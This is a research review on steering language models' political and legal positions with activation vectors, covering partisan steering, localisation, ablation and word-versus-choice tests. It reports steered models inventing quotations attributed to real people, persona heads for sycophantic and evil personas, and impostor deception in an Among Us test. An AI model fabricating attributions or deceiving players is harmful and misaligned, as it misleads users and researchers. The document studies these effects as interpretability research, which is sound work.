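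Tam steered the model by pushing its activations at layer 18 towards one party or the other while it completed 150 unfinished sentences. Each push was 15% to 30% as long as the activations, stronger than the 10% that worked best on Gemma in the informal Supreme Court study. She describes three patterns in the results.

In the first, the model reversed its stance. It completed "Medicare for All would" by praising universal coverage when pushed left and predicting "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right.

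In the second, the model's register changed but its stance did not. It criticised the repeal of Obamacare whether it was shifted left or right, but it quoted Harry Reid, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, when shifted left and cited three medical charities when shifted right.

In the third, the model generated invented quotations and attributed them to real people whose politics broadly fitted the push. Tam could not trace the statements. For example, a rightward answer about Medicare quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks as forecasting a tax increase of 20% to 30%.

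In law, the first pattern corresponds to a changed outcome and the second to a surface shift. The third could badly mislead a legal experiment, because a steered model might attribute an invented passage to Scalia or Brennan, and a researcher who counted citations would record the citation as evidence that the model had changed its interpretive method.

Tam doesn't report how often each pattern occurred across the 150 sentences. She prints results for five sentences, four of which concern policy. The model moved to the parties' usual sides on Medicare and the minimum wage, did not change sides on Obamacare, and moved the wrong way on the Supreme Court.

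### The wrong answer about the Supreme Court

The prompt was "Packing the Supreme Court would be". Some Democrats want to add seats to the Court, which Republicans generally oppose. When Tam pushed the model left, it called expansion a "grave threat" to democracy, in words it attributed to Barack Obama. When she pushed it right, it first called expansion a power grab by Trump, then explained that the Constitution does not set the number of justices, that Congress has changed the number before, and that a law setting it at 13 would be constitutional. Tam cites the Obama quotation as an example of the model making things up, but doesn't mention that the positions are reversed.

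The wording may explain part of this result. Mostly opponents of court expansion call it "packing", so the sentence is slanted against the idea even without steering. With the party direction ablated, the model still called it "a disaster for American democracy", this time under an invented byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley. Steering the model left may have put a Democrat's name on a hostile answer it would have given anyway.

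The rightward answer is harder to classify because it covers both whether Congress may add seats, a legal question, and whether it should, a political one. A person can consistently call expansion a power grab and admit that the Constitution allows it. A single score for or against expansion would not separate the legal view from the political one.

One completion is far too little to show whether the method of legal interpretation changed as well. The rightward answer relies on what the Constitution's text leaves out, which looks a little like textualism, and reaches a conclusion that many Democrats would welcome. The Republican direction might produce such an answer if it included some textualism. To test this properly, one would ask the model in neutral words whether Congress may add seats, sample many answers, and score lawfulness and desirability separately.

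Tam also steered the model on questions with no explicit political content. When she asked for the best places to move to, steering left produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while steering right produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. The answers to her questions about cars and home energy showed no such partisan split. As an easy check on a legal vector, a researcher could ask a model steered towards originalism where to live. If its recommendations shift towards the cities on the rightward list, the vector is changing more than the model's theory of legal interpretation.

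### More than one political direction

Steering a model along a political direction may change what it writes without changing what it decides. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used Kim and colleagues' method to build steering vectors and tested them on new tasks in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, the models labelled 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it label more of the statements conservative, as if its own position had become the centre. Qwen mostly did the same. In Llama 3.1, the model Tam used, the effect usually ran the other way, but this depended on how many attention heads Zhang steered.

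In another task, the models predicted how a liberal or a conservative would vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They predicted that the liberal would favour Biden however strongly Zhang steered them. Their predictions for the conservative shifted weakly and erratically, and steering to the right sometimes made Llama 2 more likely to pick Biden. In a longer thesis with the same main title, Zhang (2026) suggests that a vote may depend on other things the model represents, such as its knowledge of the candidates. The prompt also told the model which side the voter was on, so steering may have had little further effect.

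In a legal experiment, too, a push might change how the model describes the arguments in a brief without changing its vote on the case. Removing the direction that predicts politicians' scores also does not necessarily remove whatever drives the model's choices.

"Left" and "right" also cover several disagreements, which *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides into four.

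| Area | Left-leaning idea | Right-leaning idea |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They had GPT-4o write about 10,000 statements on these themes, starting from 970 news headlines, and computed separate vectors for each idea in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layers, their probes classified held-out statements with 92% to 96% average accuracy, depending on the model.

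Some of the vectors were poorly separated in the early layers. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one method gave vectors for equality and authority that correlated at 0.85, although the scheme places equality on the left and authority on the right. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. A researcher who took a political direction from an early layer could therefore mistake a push toward authority for a push toward equality.

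Hu and colleagues support their claims about steering mainly with examples. Asked about inherited wealth, Mistral 7B gave both sides without steering, defended inheritance enthusiastically when steered towards pro-market views at a strength of 2, and repeated fragments of phrases at 2.5. In another example, steering to the right made "negative" a likely next word on taxing the rich, but the last two layers replaced it with the beginning of what was probably "subjective". Steering can therefore have an effect in the middle layers that doesn't appear in the final answer.

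The civil dimension is the difficult one to apply to an originalist vector. The scheme counts liberty as left-leaning and includes guns among its civil topics, but in the United States the defenders of gun rights are mostly conservatives. Originalist judges have sided with both gun owners and criminal defendants, so their rulings can look right-wing on one topic and left-wing on another, and no single left–right direction describes them well.

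The link between method and party is also partly American, which makes foreign law an attractive test. Translating the question would not be enough, because political steering in one language can also shift answers in others. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B by shifting a quarter of its attention heads along the difference between average activations for liberal and conservative English texts. They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions. The English answers moved to the intended side under all 11 wordings of the request, and the same English-derived steering vectors also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

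Some of that movement may come from missing answers, because the average position can change depending on which questions drop out. At the strength used for the main results, a leftward push raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. In English, the average never rose above 1.4. Still, American political leanings seem to carry over between languages, so a useful foreign case would need a dispute that American party lines don't help to predict, not just a different language.

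### Cases where method and party disagree

American law has such disputes too. In some well-known cases, a justice appointed by a Republican president relied on the text or the history to reach a result that conservatives would not usually want.

| Case | Dispute | Side the majority's method favoured | Side conservatives would usually favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) | Firing someone for being gay or transgender | Employee | Employer |
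| *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) | Using the recorded statement of a witness who does not testify | Defendant | Prosecution |
| *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) | A state prosecution on land once promised to the Creek Nation | Defendant | State |

In *Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch interpreted a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex. He reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has treated the man differently because of his sex. In *Crawford*, Justice Scalia relied on what the right to confront witnesses meant at the founding. In *McGirt*, Gorsuch and the four liberal justices found that Congress had never passed a law ending the Creek reservation. Chief Justice Roberts dissented and gave more weight to the wider history.

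Crossing cases like these help distinguish a change of legal view from a change of political side, which ordinary cases do not. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which recognised a personal right to keep a gun at home, originalism and conservatism both favoured the gun owner, so a vector that strengthens either one should move the model towards the gun owner. In *Crawford*, an originalist vector should move it towards the defendant and a conservative one towards the prosecution.

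With enough cases of both kinds, a researcher can estimate how much each part contributes. Let M be the shift in the logit margin due to method and P the shift due to politics, and measure every shift towards the conservative result. If the two effects simply add up, then

shift in ordinary cases = P + M

shift in crossing cases = P − M.

Suppose that steering moves the margin by 0.9 in ordinary cases and by 0.5 in crossing cases. Then P is half the sum, or 0.7, and M is half the difference, or 0.2. The vector is mostly political, but a test on only cases like *Heller* would have shown a large effect that appeared originalist. If the shift in crossing cases had been −0.3, P would be 0.3 and M would be 0.6.

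The three cases in the table need some care. The dissenters in *Bostock* also argued as textualists and said that nobody in 1964 would have understood the law as Gorsuch did, so a textualist model could reasonably side with either the majority or the dissent. In *Crawford*, all nine justices voted for the defendant, so the case can distinguish originalism from a preference for prosecutors, but not from liberalism or living constitutionalism.

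The side relying on text or history also won all three cases, so a model that remembers the outcomes has little room to move towards that side. A researcher would therefore want disguised versions of these cases, as well as other cases that the originalist side lost. One candidate is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), where Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had no power to ban home-grown marijuana that California allowed for medical use.

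Researchers could also use crossing cases when building the vector, to keep politics out of it. If half the opinions in each set of texts reach a conservative result, the political term in the earlier equation disappears, because v = m + (0.5 − 0.5)c = m. It is difficult to find enough living constitutionalist opinions with conservative results, so a researcher might have to write some.

### Subtracting the political direction

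Another approach is to clean the vector after building it. The researcher finds a political direction p of length 1, perhaps from tweets as Tam did, and applies the ablation formula to v itself:

v′ = v − (v·p)p.

Take an invented originalist vector v = (3, 4) and a political direction p = (1, 0). Then v·p = 3, and

v′ = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4).

Adding v′ no longer moves the activations along p. Since v′ has length 4 and the original vector has length 5, the researcher should rescale v′ to (0, 5) before comparing their effects. Otherwise, v′ might have a smaller effect only because it is shorter.

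The overlap here is 3/5, or 0.6, on a scale where 0 means the vectors are perpendicular and 1 means they point the same way. Two random directions in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation would typically overlap by about 0.016. Vectors computed from real text tend to overlap more than random ones, but 0.6 would still suggest that the originalist vector had a substantial political component.

If v′ still makes the model rule as an originalist would, the political content along p did not cause the effect. If the effect disappears, v probably worked through p. The effect could well disappear, since Wang and colleagues' acquittal vectors lost most of theirs after a similar subtraction.

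But subtracting one direction may not remove all of the vector's political component. Suppose the model's political direction is q = (0.8, 0.6), and the researcher's p only approximates it. The original vector (3, 4) has a component of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8 along q. The cleaned vector (0, 4) still has a component of 2.4 along q, so the subtraction has removed only half of the political component.

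Tam's ablation results suggest that this would happen in practice. She removed the party direction from the model's activations, which is more drastic than removing it from a steering vector. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, but the one about Medicare for All still called it "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread throughout its weights rather than lie along one axis, that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild it from other information.

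Her figures at least partly support the second explanation. The probe's direction and the difference of means had different AUCs, so they cannot have pointed the same way. Removing the probe's direction must therefore have left some average difference between Republican and Democratic tweets in the activations.

The obvious remedy is to subtract several directions at once, such as Tam's two and the four from Hu and colleagues. Each added direction makes it more likely that the subtraction removes all the political content, but also that it removes some of the legal content.

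### Can law and politics be separated at all?

Some would call the attempt misguided, because a legal philosophy is partly political. Zheng and colleagues concede that legal philosophy and ideology can't be cleanly separated on one of LePhilBench's fourteen dimensions. A judge may be an originalist because she thinks elected legislatures, not courts, should decide when the law changes, which is a view about who should hold power. A researcher who subtracts everything political from the judge's philosophy may also remove her reason for holding it.

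The same objection applies to the invented vector (3, 4). Suppose the 3 stands for respect for long-standing practice, which originalism and conservatism share. Then (0, 4) is not a purer form of originalism. It is a position that perhaps no judge has ever held, and steering with it might well have no recognisable effect.

There is some evidence that a judge's legal views can differ from his political side's preferences. Zheng and colleagues' profiles of the justices improved predictions almost as much without the dimension for conservatism and liberalism. But other dimensions in the profile, such as the one on equality, can also carry political information, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Gorsuch's opinions in *Bostock* and *McGirt* are better evidence, since a judge who used his method only as a cover for his party's preferences would have had little reason to write either.

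The objection weakens subtraction more than it weakens crossing cases, because subtraction requires a political direction that has no legal content, and such a direction may not exist. Crossing cases only require that a legal method and a party sometimes favour different sides, which they plainly do. A researcher with time for only one would do better to write more crossing cases.

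## Does a successful shift show where the position is held?

Pushing along the party direction in Llama 3.1 8B reversed the model's stance on Medicare for All, but some of its partisan lean remained after Tam ablated that direction. So pushing along a direction can change a model's stance even if its lean doesn't depend on that direction alone. Saying that a model "keeps its position" at a site (any layer, attention head, neuron or direction) can mean four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest claim.

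| Claim about a site | Experiment that supports it | Closest result on law or politics |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be decoded there | Train a probe on the site's activations and test it on new cases, alongside probes trained on shuffled labels | Probes predicted which principles drove Supreme Court opinions |
| Pushing there changes the answer | Add a vector at the site, and compare it with random vectors and with pushes elsewhere | Acquittal vectors lowered the guilty margin more than random ones |
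| Removing the site abolishes the tendency | Ablate the site, then check that other abilities survive and that ablating random sites has less effect | A lean remained after Tam's ablation |
| The model normally uses the site to decide | Copy the site's activations between two ordinary runs with different answers, and see how far the answer follows | None |

### Why a good detector can push the wrong way

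Most steering relies on the assumption that adding a vector that detects a trait will strengthen that trait in the model. For example, if originalist passages lie further along a vector than other passages, adding the vector should make the model more originalist. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many vectors that instead weaken the trait they detect.

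One study computed difference-of-means vectors μ for five concepts in individual attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. Some vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well but suppressed the concept when added. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model became steadily less wealth-seeking as the steering strength α increased.

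Adding αμ always makes the steered head look more like a head reading about the concept, because

(h + αμ)·μ = h·μ + α‖μ‖².

But later layers may respond to that change in the opposite way. As a rough comparison, hard braking is good evidence that a car was going fast, but braking harder slows it down. When Torop and colleagues added an inverted vector, the attention heads in later layers that best detected the concept tended to shift as if the concept were absent. The direction of that shift correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as normal or inverted. They treat the shift as a symptom of the inversion, whose cause they leave open.

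Torop and colleagues searched for inverted vectors and kept the three strongest for each of 15 combinations of model and concept. Their 45 examples therefore show that such vectors exist in every combination, but not how common they are. A further test suggests they are common enough to affect steering in practice. The researchers steered many of the heads that best detected each concept at once, first with the usual sign and then with the sign flipped for heads that looked inverted. Flipping gave better results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma, steering with the usual sign left truthfulness at its starting value of 0.71, while flipping raised it to 0.82. When the researchers tried to reduce truthfulness, the usual sign increased it to 0.75 and flipping lowered it to 0.65.

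Inverted vectors are unlikely to explain why pushing Gemma away from a constitutional principle so often backfired in the informal Supreme Court study. An inverted vector would also backfire when pushing towards the principle, and those pushes mostly worked. But the totals combine vectors for different principles, so a few could still have been inverted.

### Many places to push

Researchers have had reason to doubt the link between storing and editing since 2023, when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model that is now very old. To find where a fact was stored, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the name of the fact's subject, so that the model could no longer complete the sentence, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time:

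tracing effect = P(right answer, noise and restored layers) − P(right answer, noise only).

For example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from about 92% to 0.1%. The layers that restore this probability presumably store the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at several layers.

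The tracing results did not predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing placed there most strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to predict. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

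Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with steering. Their first result looked like good evidence for localisation. They used probes to choose the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, another old model, that best detected truthful answers. Steering those heads with a difference of means made the model's answers clearly better than steering 16 random heads did.

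However, the same activations had determined both which heads they chose and which vectors they added, and a head that separates truthful and false answers poorly will also tend to produce a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but trained edits at the random heads often did too. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five worked just as well, though none of the five was good at detecting truthfulness, so an edit can work at a head where decoding truthfulness largely fails.

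A trained edit can adjust its strength to each input, so it has more freedom than a fixed αv. A researcher using an ordinary steering vector may well see real differences between heads, but they may come from the quality of the vectors. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the test compares the probabilities of fixed answers. Many legal experiments measure something similar, so they could find a "best" site that has no special control over what the model writes.

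Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, argue that an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim of localisation. It should also leave unrelated words alone and change as few places as possible. These requirements are sensible, but Wang and Veitch's single-head edits show that a very small edit can still have several equally good alternatives. The direction may not be unique either, since Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors for GPT2-XL several times on a simple completion task and got different directions each time.

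### Different vectors, one route

Different steering vectors may still affect the output by the same route. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied this for refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B with difference-of-means vectors. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two other kinds of vector, one to predict text showing the desired behaviour and one to favour such text over its opposite.

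They then looked for a circuit, a subset of the connections between the model's components that is enough to produce the effect. They steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections preserved 85% of the effect. The three kinds of vector were only modestly similar (overlaps of 0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. A random circuit twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

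Cheng and colleagues could also set up to about 85% of the numbers in a vector to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama without losing much of its effect. The vectors still kept most of their effect when the researchers deleted up to about 40% of the numbers at random, so the information is evidently redundant. The small set of numbers that survived may therefore be one of several that would have been enough, and its size doesn't establish that the effect is precisely localised.

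Within each model, the researchers applied every vector at the same layer and traced connections only from that layer onwards. The shared circuit therefore shows how a change at that layer reaches the output, but it doesn't show that the layer normally determines whether the model refuses. The circuit also contains about 900 connections in Gemma and 13,500 in Llama, so it isn't a single site. If quite different vectors can use the same circuit, the success of one vector is weak evidence that the model represents a concept along exactly that vector's direction.

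Refusal also differs from legal judgement. Developers train models to refuse, and the first few words of a reply often show whether the model has refused. A ruling on a disputed clause depends on the facts, the text, the precedents and a method for weighing them, which may affect the model's answer through different routes. Cheng and colleagues warn that some of their findings may apply only to refusal.

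### Removing "legal neurons"

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, used removal to search seven open models for neurons specific to law. They used three sets of multiple-choice legal questions: LexEval from China, CaseHOLD from the United States (part of the LexGLUE collection) and LEXam from Switzerland. Their controls were tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

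They gave each neuron the score

A = h × ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how far P would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They averaged it over training questions, took the top 0.5% of neurons and set those to zero on new questions. This was between about 1,300 and 9,300 neurons, depending on the model. For comparison, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

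| Model and legal test | Accuracy, untouched | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LexEval | 64.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LexEval | 28.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LEXam | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CaseHOLD | 53.4% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LEXam | 35.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Turning off random neurons tripled Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Swiss questions and removed most of Gemma's. Onami and colleagues report that it left performance almost unchanged, which is roughly true of Qwen3-8B on LexEval but not of several other legal results.

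The scores near zero are too low to reflect only a loss of legal knowledge. CaseHOLD offers five options, so a model with no legal knowledge would score about 20% by guessing. On the common-sense test, which has two options, guessing would score about 50%, but suppression lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.8% to 0%. The damaged models had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. Formatting problems might also explain why GPT-OSS-20B scored only 6.2% on LexEval when unmodified and 18.3% after random damage.

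The other tests are a better check on whether the neurons are specialised. In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, turning off the neurons chosen for one test mostly preserved performance on the others. In the two Qwen models, it lowered performance on nearly every test. Onami and colleagues then excluded the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tests. GPT-OSS-20B had none of these, but Llama 3.1 8B had 2,055 out of 5,570. In every model, turning off the remaining neurons mainly lowered performance on the test they were chosen for.

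The remaining neurons are specialized, but perhaps not for law. Neurons specific to law should matter for all three legal tests and for none of the four controls. Onami and colleagues found only a weak tendency for scores on the legal tests to fall together, in three models. The sets of neurons chosen for the legal tests overlapped with each other more than most sets did, but in four models they also overlapped substantially with the sets for medicine and common sense. Neurons chosen for LexEval might respond to Chinese text or to the layout of its questions.

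Every question also had an official correct answer, so even a cleaner result would only identify the neurons a model needs for legal exams. A model could lose those neurons without changing its view on whether a constitution's meaning is fixed.

### Heads that carry manner

Removal worked much more cleanly in a study of personality. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the attention heads behind six personas, including humorous, passionate, sycophantic and evil. They measured how much each head contributed to the persona vector at the output of its layer:

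contribution = (the head's part of the vector) · (the whole layer's vector).

Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B stood out for all six personas, as did three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, the researchers set these heads to zero, then high-contribution heads in two other layers, while a prompt told the model to adopt a persona. The persona scores fell sharply, but the text stayed coherent and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held steady. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

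This is good evidence that the personas depended on those heads, at least when a prompt had asked for a persona. The information the heads carry is less clear. They may convey a general instruction about how to speak, since the same three serve such different personas, and Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads". Such heads were less localised in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where they appeared in several layers.

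A researcher looking for originalism could easily find heads like these. If she asked a model to write as an originalist and then as a living constitutionalist, the two sets of answers would differ in tone and vocabulary throughout, while the ruling might take up one sentence. Removing the heads that contributed most to this difference could then stop the model from sounding like Scalia without changing any of its rulings, in which case she would have correctly located only a change in style.

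Style and judgement may not be fully separable, though. Izawa and colleagues found that strengthening harmful personas through these heads sometimes impaired knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. They conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and depend on circuits that extend beyond these heads.

Ablating a site can also fail to show that the model uses it. Other components sometimes take over when one stops working, so a legal tendency that survives an ablation may have depended on the ablated site before.

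### What does the model do by itself?

Showing that a model normally uses a site is harder. Activation patching can help because it inserts activations from another ordinary run, but it is less reliable when a researcher patches only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can create an effect the model does not otherwise have.

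Suppose a component has two activations, with values (2, 0) for prompt A and (−2, 0) for prompt B. The first activation differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the answer, since the logit margin equals its value, but it is zero for both prompts.

| What the researcher copies from A into B | Resulting vector | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole vector | (2, 0) | 0 |
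| Only the part along (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Only the part along (1, −1) | (0, −2) | −2 |

Copying the whole vector changes nothing, so this component doesn't contribute to the difference in how the model treats the two prompts. But copying only the part along (1, 1) raises the margin to 2, because that direction combines the first number, which differs between the prompts, with the second, which affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

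They found such directions in real models, both in a task about which of two people receives something and in factual recall. They also show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway at a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found. Patching can also find a direction that the model does use. They found one in the first task and confirmed it by examining how the model computed its answer.

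Wu and other researchers disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the problem to how researchers train the directions. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, as 2 and −2 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible after patching, so the training favors such parts.

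Tanyel and Ayvaz's example is a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judging movie reviews. Copying the whole final state from one run to another moved the margin exactly as far as swapping the reviews would. Copying one trained direction of that state moved the margin three times as far. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of swapping the reviews, most of the excess disappeared. At some sites inside the network, directions trained the usual way also had effects where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

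Copying the whole state is therefore a useful comparison for any direction that seems to control a legal answer. But it also copies the facts of the case, so even a large effect would show only that something at the site matters to the answer.

Judged against the same reference, Wang and colleagues' acquittals reveal little about where a model normally decides guilt. In their main test pairs, the model had answered "guilty" to both versions of the case, so copying a complete layer from one run to the other would not change the verdict. A push that produces an acquittal makes the model give a verdict it gave in neither run. Similarly, steering a purposivist model into originalism would give it a position it did not hold. To find out what its purposivism depends on, a researcher would have to start from cases that the model decides differently without any push.

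## How can a changed position be told from changed wording?

A researcher can test whether an intervention has changed a model's legal position by comparing the model's behavior with and without it, on tasks where a change in position would produce different results from a change in vocabulary. She doesn't need to know where in the model the position is located.

### Signs of a changed position

The most obvious sign of a changed position is that the model's conclusion changes along with its argument. In a case like *Crawford*, an unsteered model might admit the absent witness's recorded statement because it seems reliable. A model steered towards originalism should exclude the statement if it reasons as Justice Scalia did. If the steered model cites founding-era trials but still admits the statement, the shift is only superficial, like the one Tam found on Obamacare.

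The change should also appear in cases and wordings that were not used to build the vector. For example, a vector built from opinions on speech and guns should affect the model's answer about whether an agency can impose fines without a jury, whether the question is if the agency "may" impose them or if the Constitution "bars" it from doing so.

A legal position also has consequences its holder may dislike. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had ordered his crew to throw undersized fish overboard after an inspector measured them. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object", which had been passed after a series of accounting scandals. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that a fish is a tangible object in ordinary English, although she called the law a bad one. A model steered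 towards textualism should sometimes accept a harsh result because the text requires it. If it follows the text only when the text helps a sympathetic party, it has probably not become a textualist.

If a model's position has changed, the change should affect its work even when nobody asks for its position. For example, a lawyer might ask the model to cut a ten-page brief to one page. A model that has become more textualist should tend to keep arguments based on a statute's wording and drop those based on committee reports. One summary is weak evidence, since a careful lawyer of any school might make the same cuts, so the researcher has to look for the tendency across many summaries.

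Finally, the position should survive counterargument and further turns of conversation, but it only needs to be about as firm as the model's ordinary positions, since many open models give up even their unsteered decisions after one opposing argument.

### When the words and the choice come apart

The clearest evidence that a model's wording is a poor guide to its decisions comes from games with imaginary money. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small and dated model, towards altruism and towards forgiveness. They computed each vector as a difference of means from the model's answers to a set of dilemmas under prompts that encouraged either the trait or its opposite.

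Each reply in a game contained a choice, such as how many dollars to give away, and a short justification. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the choice and rated how strongly the reply expressed the trait, so Sun and Zhang could compare the choice with how the reply sounded.

In the Dictator Game, one player splits $100 with a partner who has no say. The unsteered model gave away $15 on average. Steering at a strength of 3 changed both its choice and its wording. The model gave $55 and wrote much more about kindness in its justifications.

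Changes in the model's wording did not always match changes in its choices. In a game about making amends for another player's loss, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half. When the model was steered away from altruism in the Dictator Game, strengthening the steering further beyond −2 made it give more, even though it sounded more calculating. At −3, it used the word "utility" more than seven times as often as it did without steering.

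The model's words and choices differed most clearly when it was steered towards forgiveness. In the Trust Game, the model sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Here, the partner had already betrayed the model. As Sun and Zhang strengthened the forgiveness vector, GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner and point to the possible gains. Under strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30.

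The ratings did not show that the model had become less willing to part with its money. That is a problem even if the $30 can be defended as forgiving because Sun and Zhang had described forgiveness partly as a willingness to restore trust, and people often restore trust in small steps. An experimenter who relied on asking a judge model "How originalist is this opinion?" could make the same mistake, and would do better to record which side wins.

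The evidence comes from one small model. A single GPT model helped select the training answers, rated the replies and extracted the choices. But extracting a dollar figure leaves little room for bias, so the divergence itself is probably real.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other players. These changed its predictions about others more than the vectors for its own behaviour did. Lawyers similarly distinguish how a court should rule from how it will. A steered model might start to predict more originalist rulings from the Supreme Court without reading the Constitution any differently, so a test should include separate questions about how the Court should rule and how it will.

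Steering can also change what a model does in situations unlike the ones used to build the vector. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B from scenarios in which the model had to admit or hide an earlier failure. They then tested it in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players to win. With the most effective method, steering only the two impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%, so it probably changed how the impostors played and not just how much they talked about honesty.

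### Predicting a trade-off before the model writes

Another way to avoid relying on the wording is to predict the model's decision from its activations before it writes anything. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, did this for conflicts between values such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. The "constitution" in their title is a developer's list of rules for how a model should behave, not a country's constitution.

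Che and Wu wrote a constitution of 26 clauses covering ten values, along with requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants to publish the details of a friend's breakup and says the friend has agreed, which sets privacy against autonomy. A judge model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each reply preserved each value from 0 to 100. They told it to score what the reply provided, regardless of caveats and stated intentions, so a reply that praised privacy and then printed every detail should get a low privacy score. The same rule would be useful in experiments on legal questions.

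Che and Wu trained a probe for each pair of values, found the direction a that the probes had most in common, and gave each value i a position λᵢ along it. In the simplest version, the predicted margin between values i and j is

mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ)(a·h),

where h is the activation vector. A positive margin predicts that the reply will preserve value i at the expense of value j. Because every value has a position on the same scale, the positions can also predict conflicts that the probes never saw. With invented positions of 0.5 for text, 0.1 for precedent and −0.4 for purpose, the gap is 0.4 between text and precedent and 0.5 between precedent and purpose. The gap between text and purpose must then be 0.9.

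For pairs left out of training, predictions from complete replies had average AUCs of 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, Che and Wu also predicted from the last token of the prompt whether the reply would break a stated rule. These predictions, which used some labelled examples of the pair in question, had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text. So before the model starts its reply, its activations contain some information about which value it will sacrifice.

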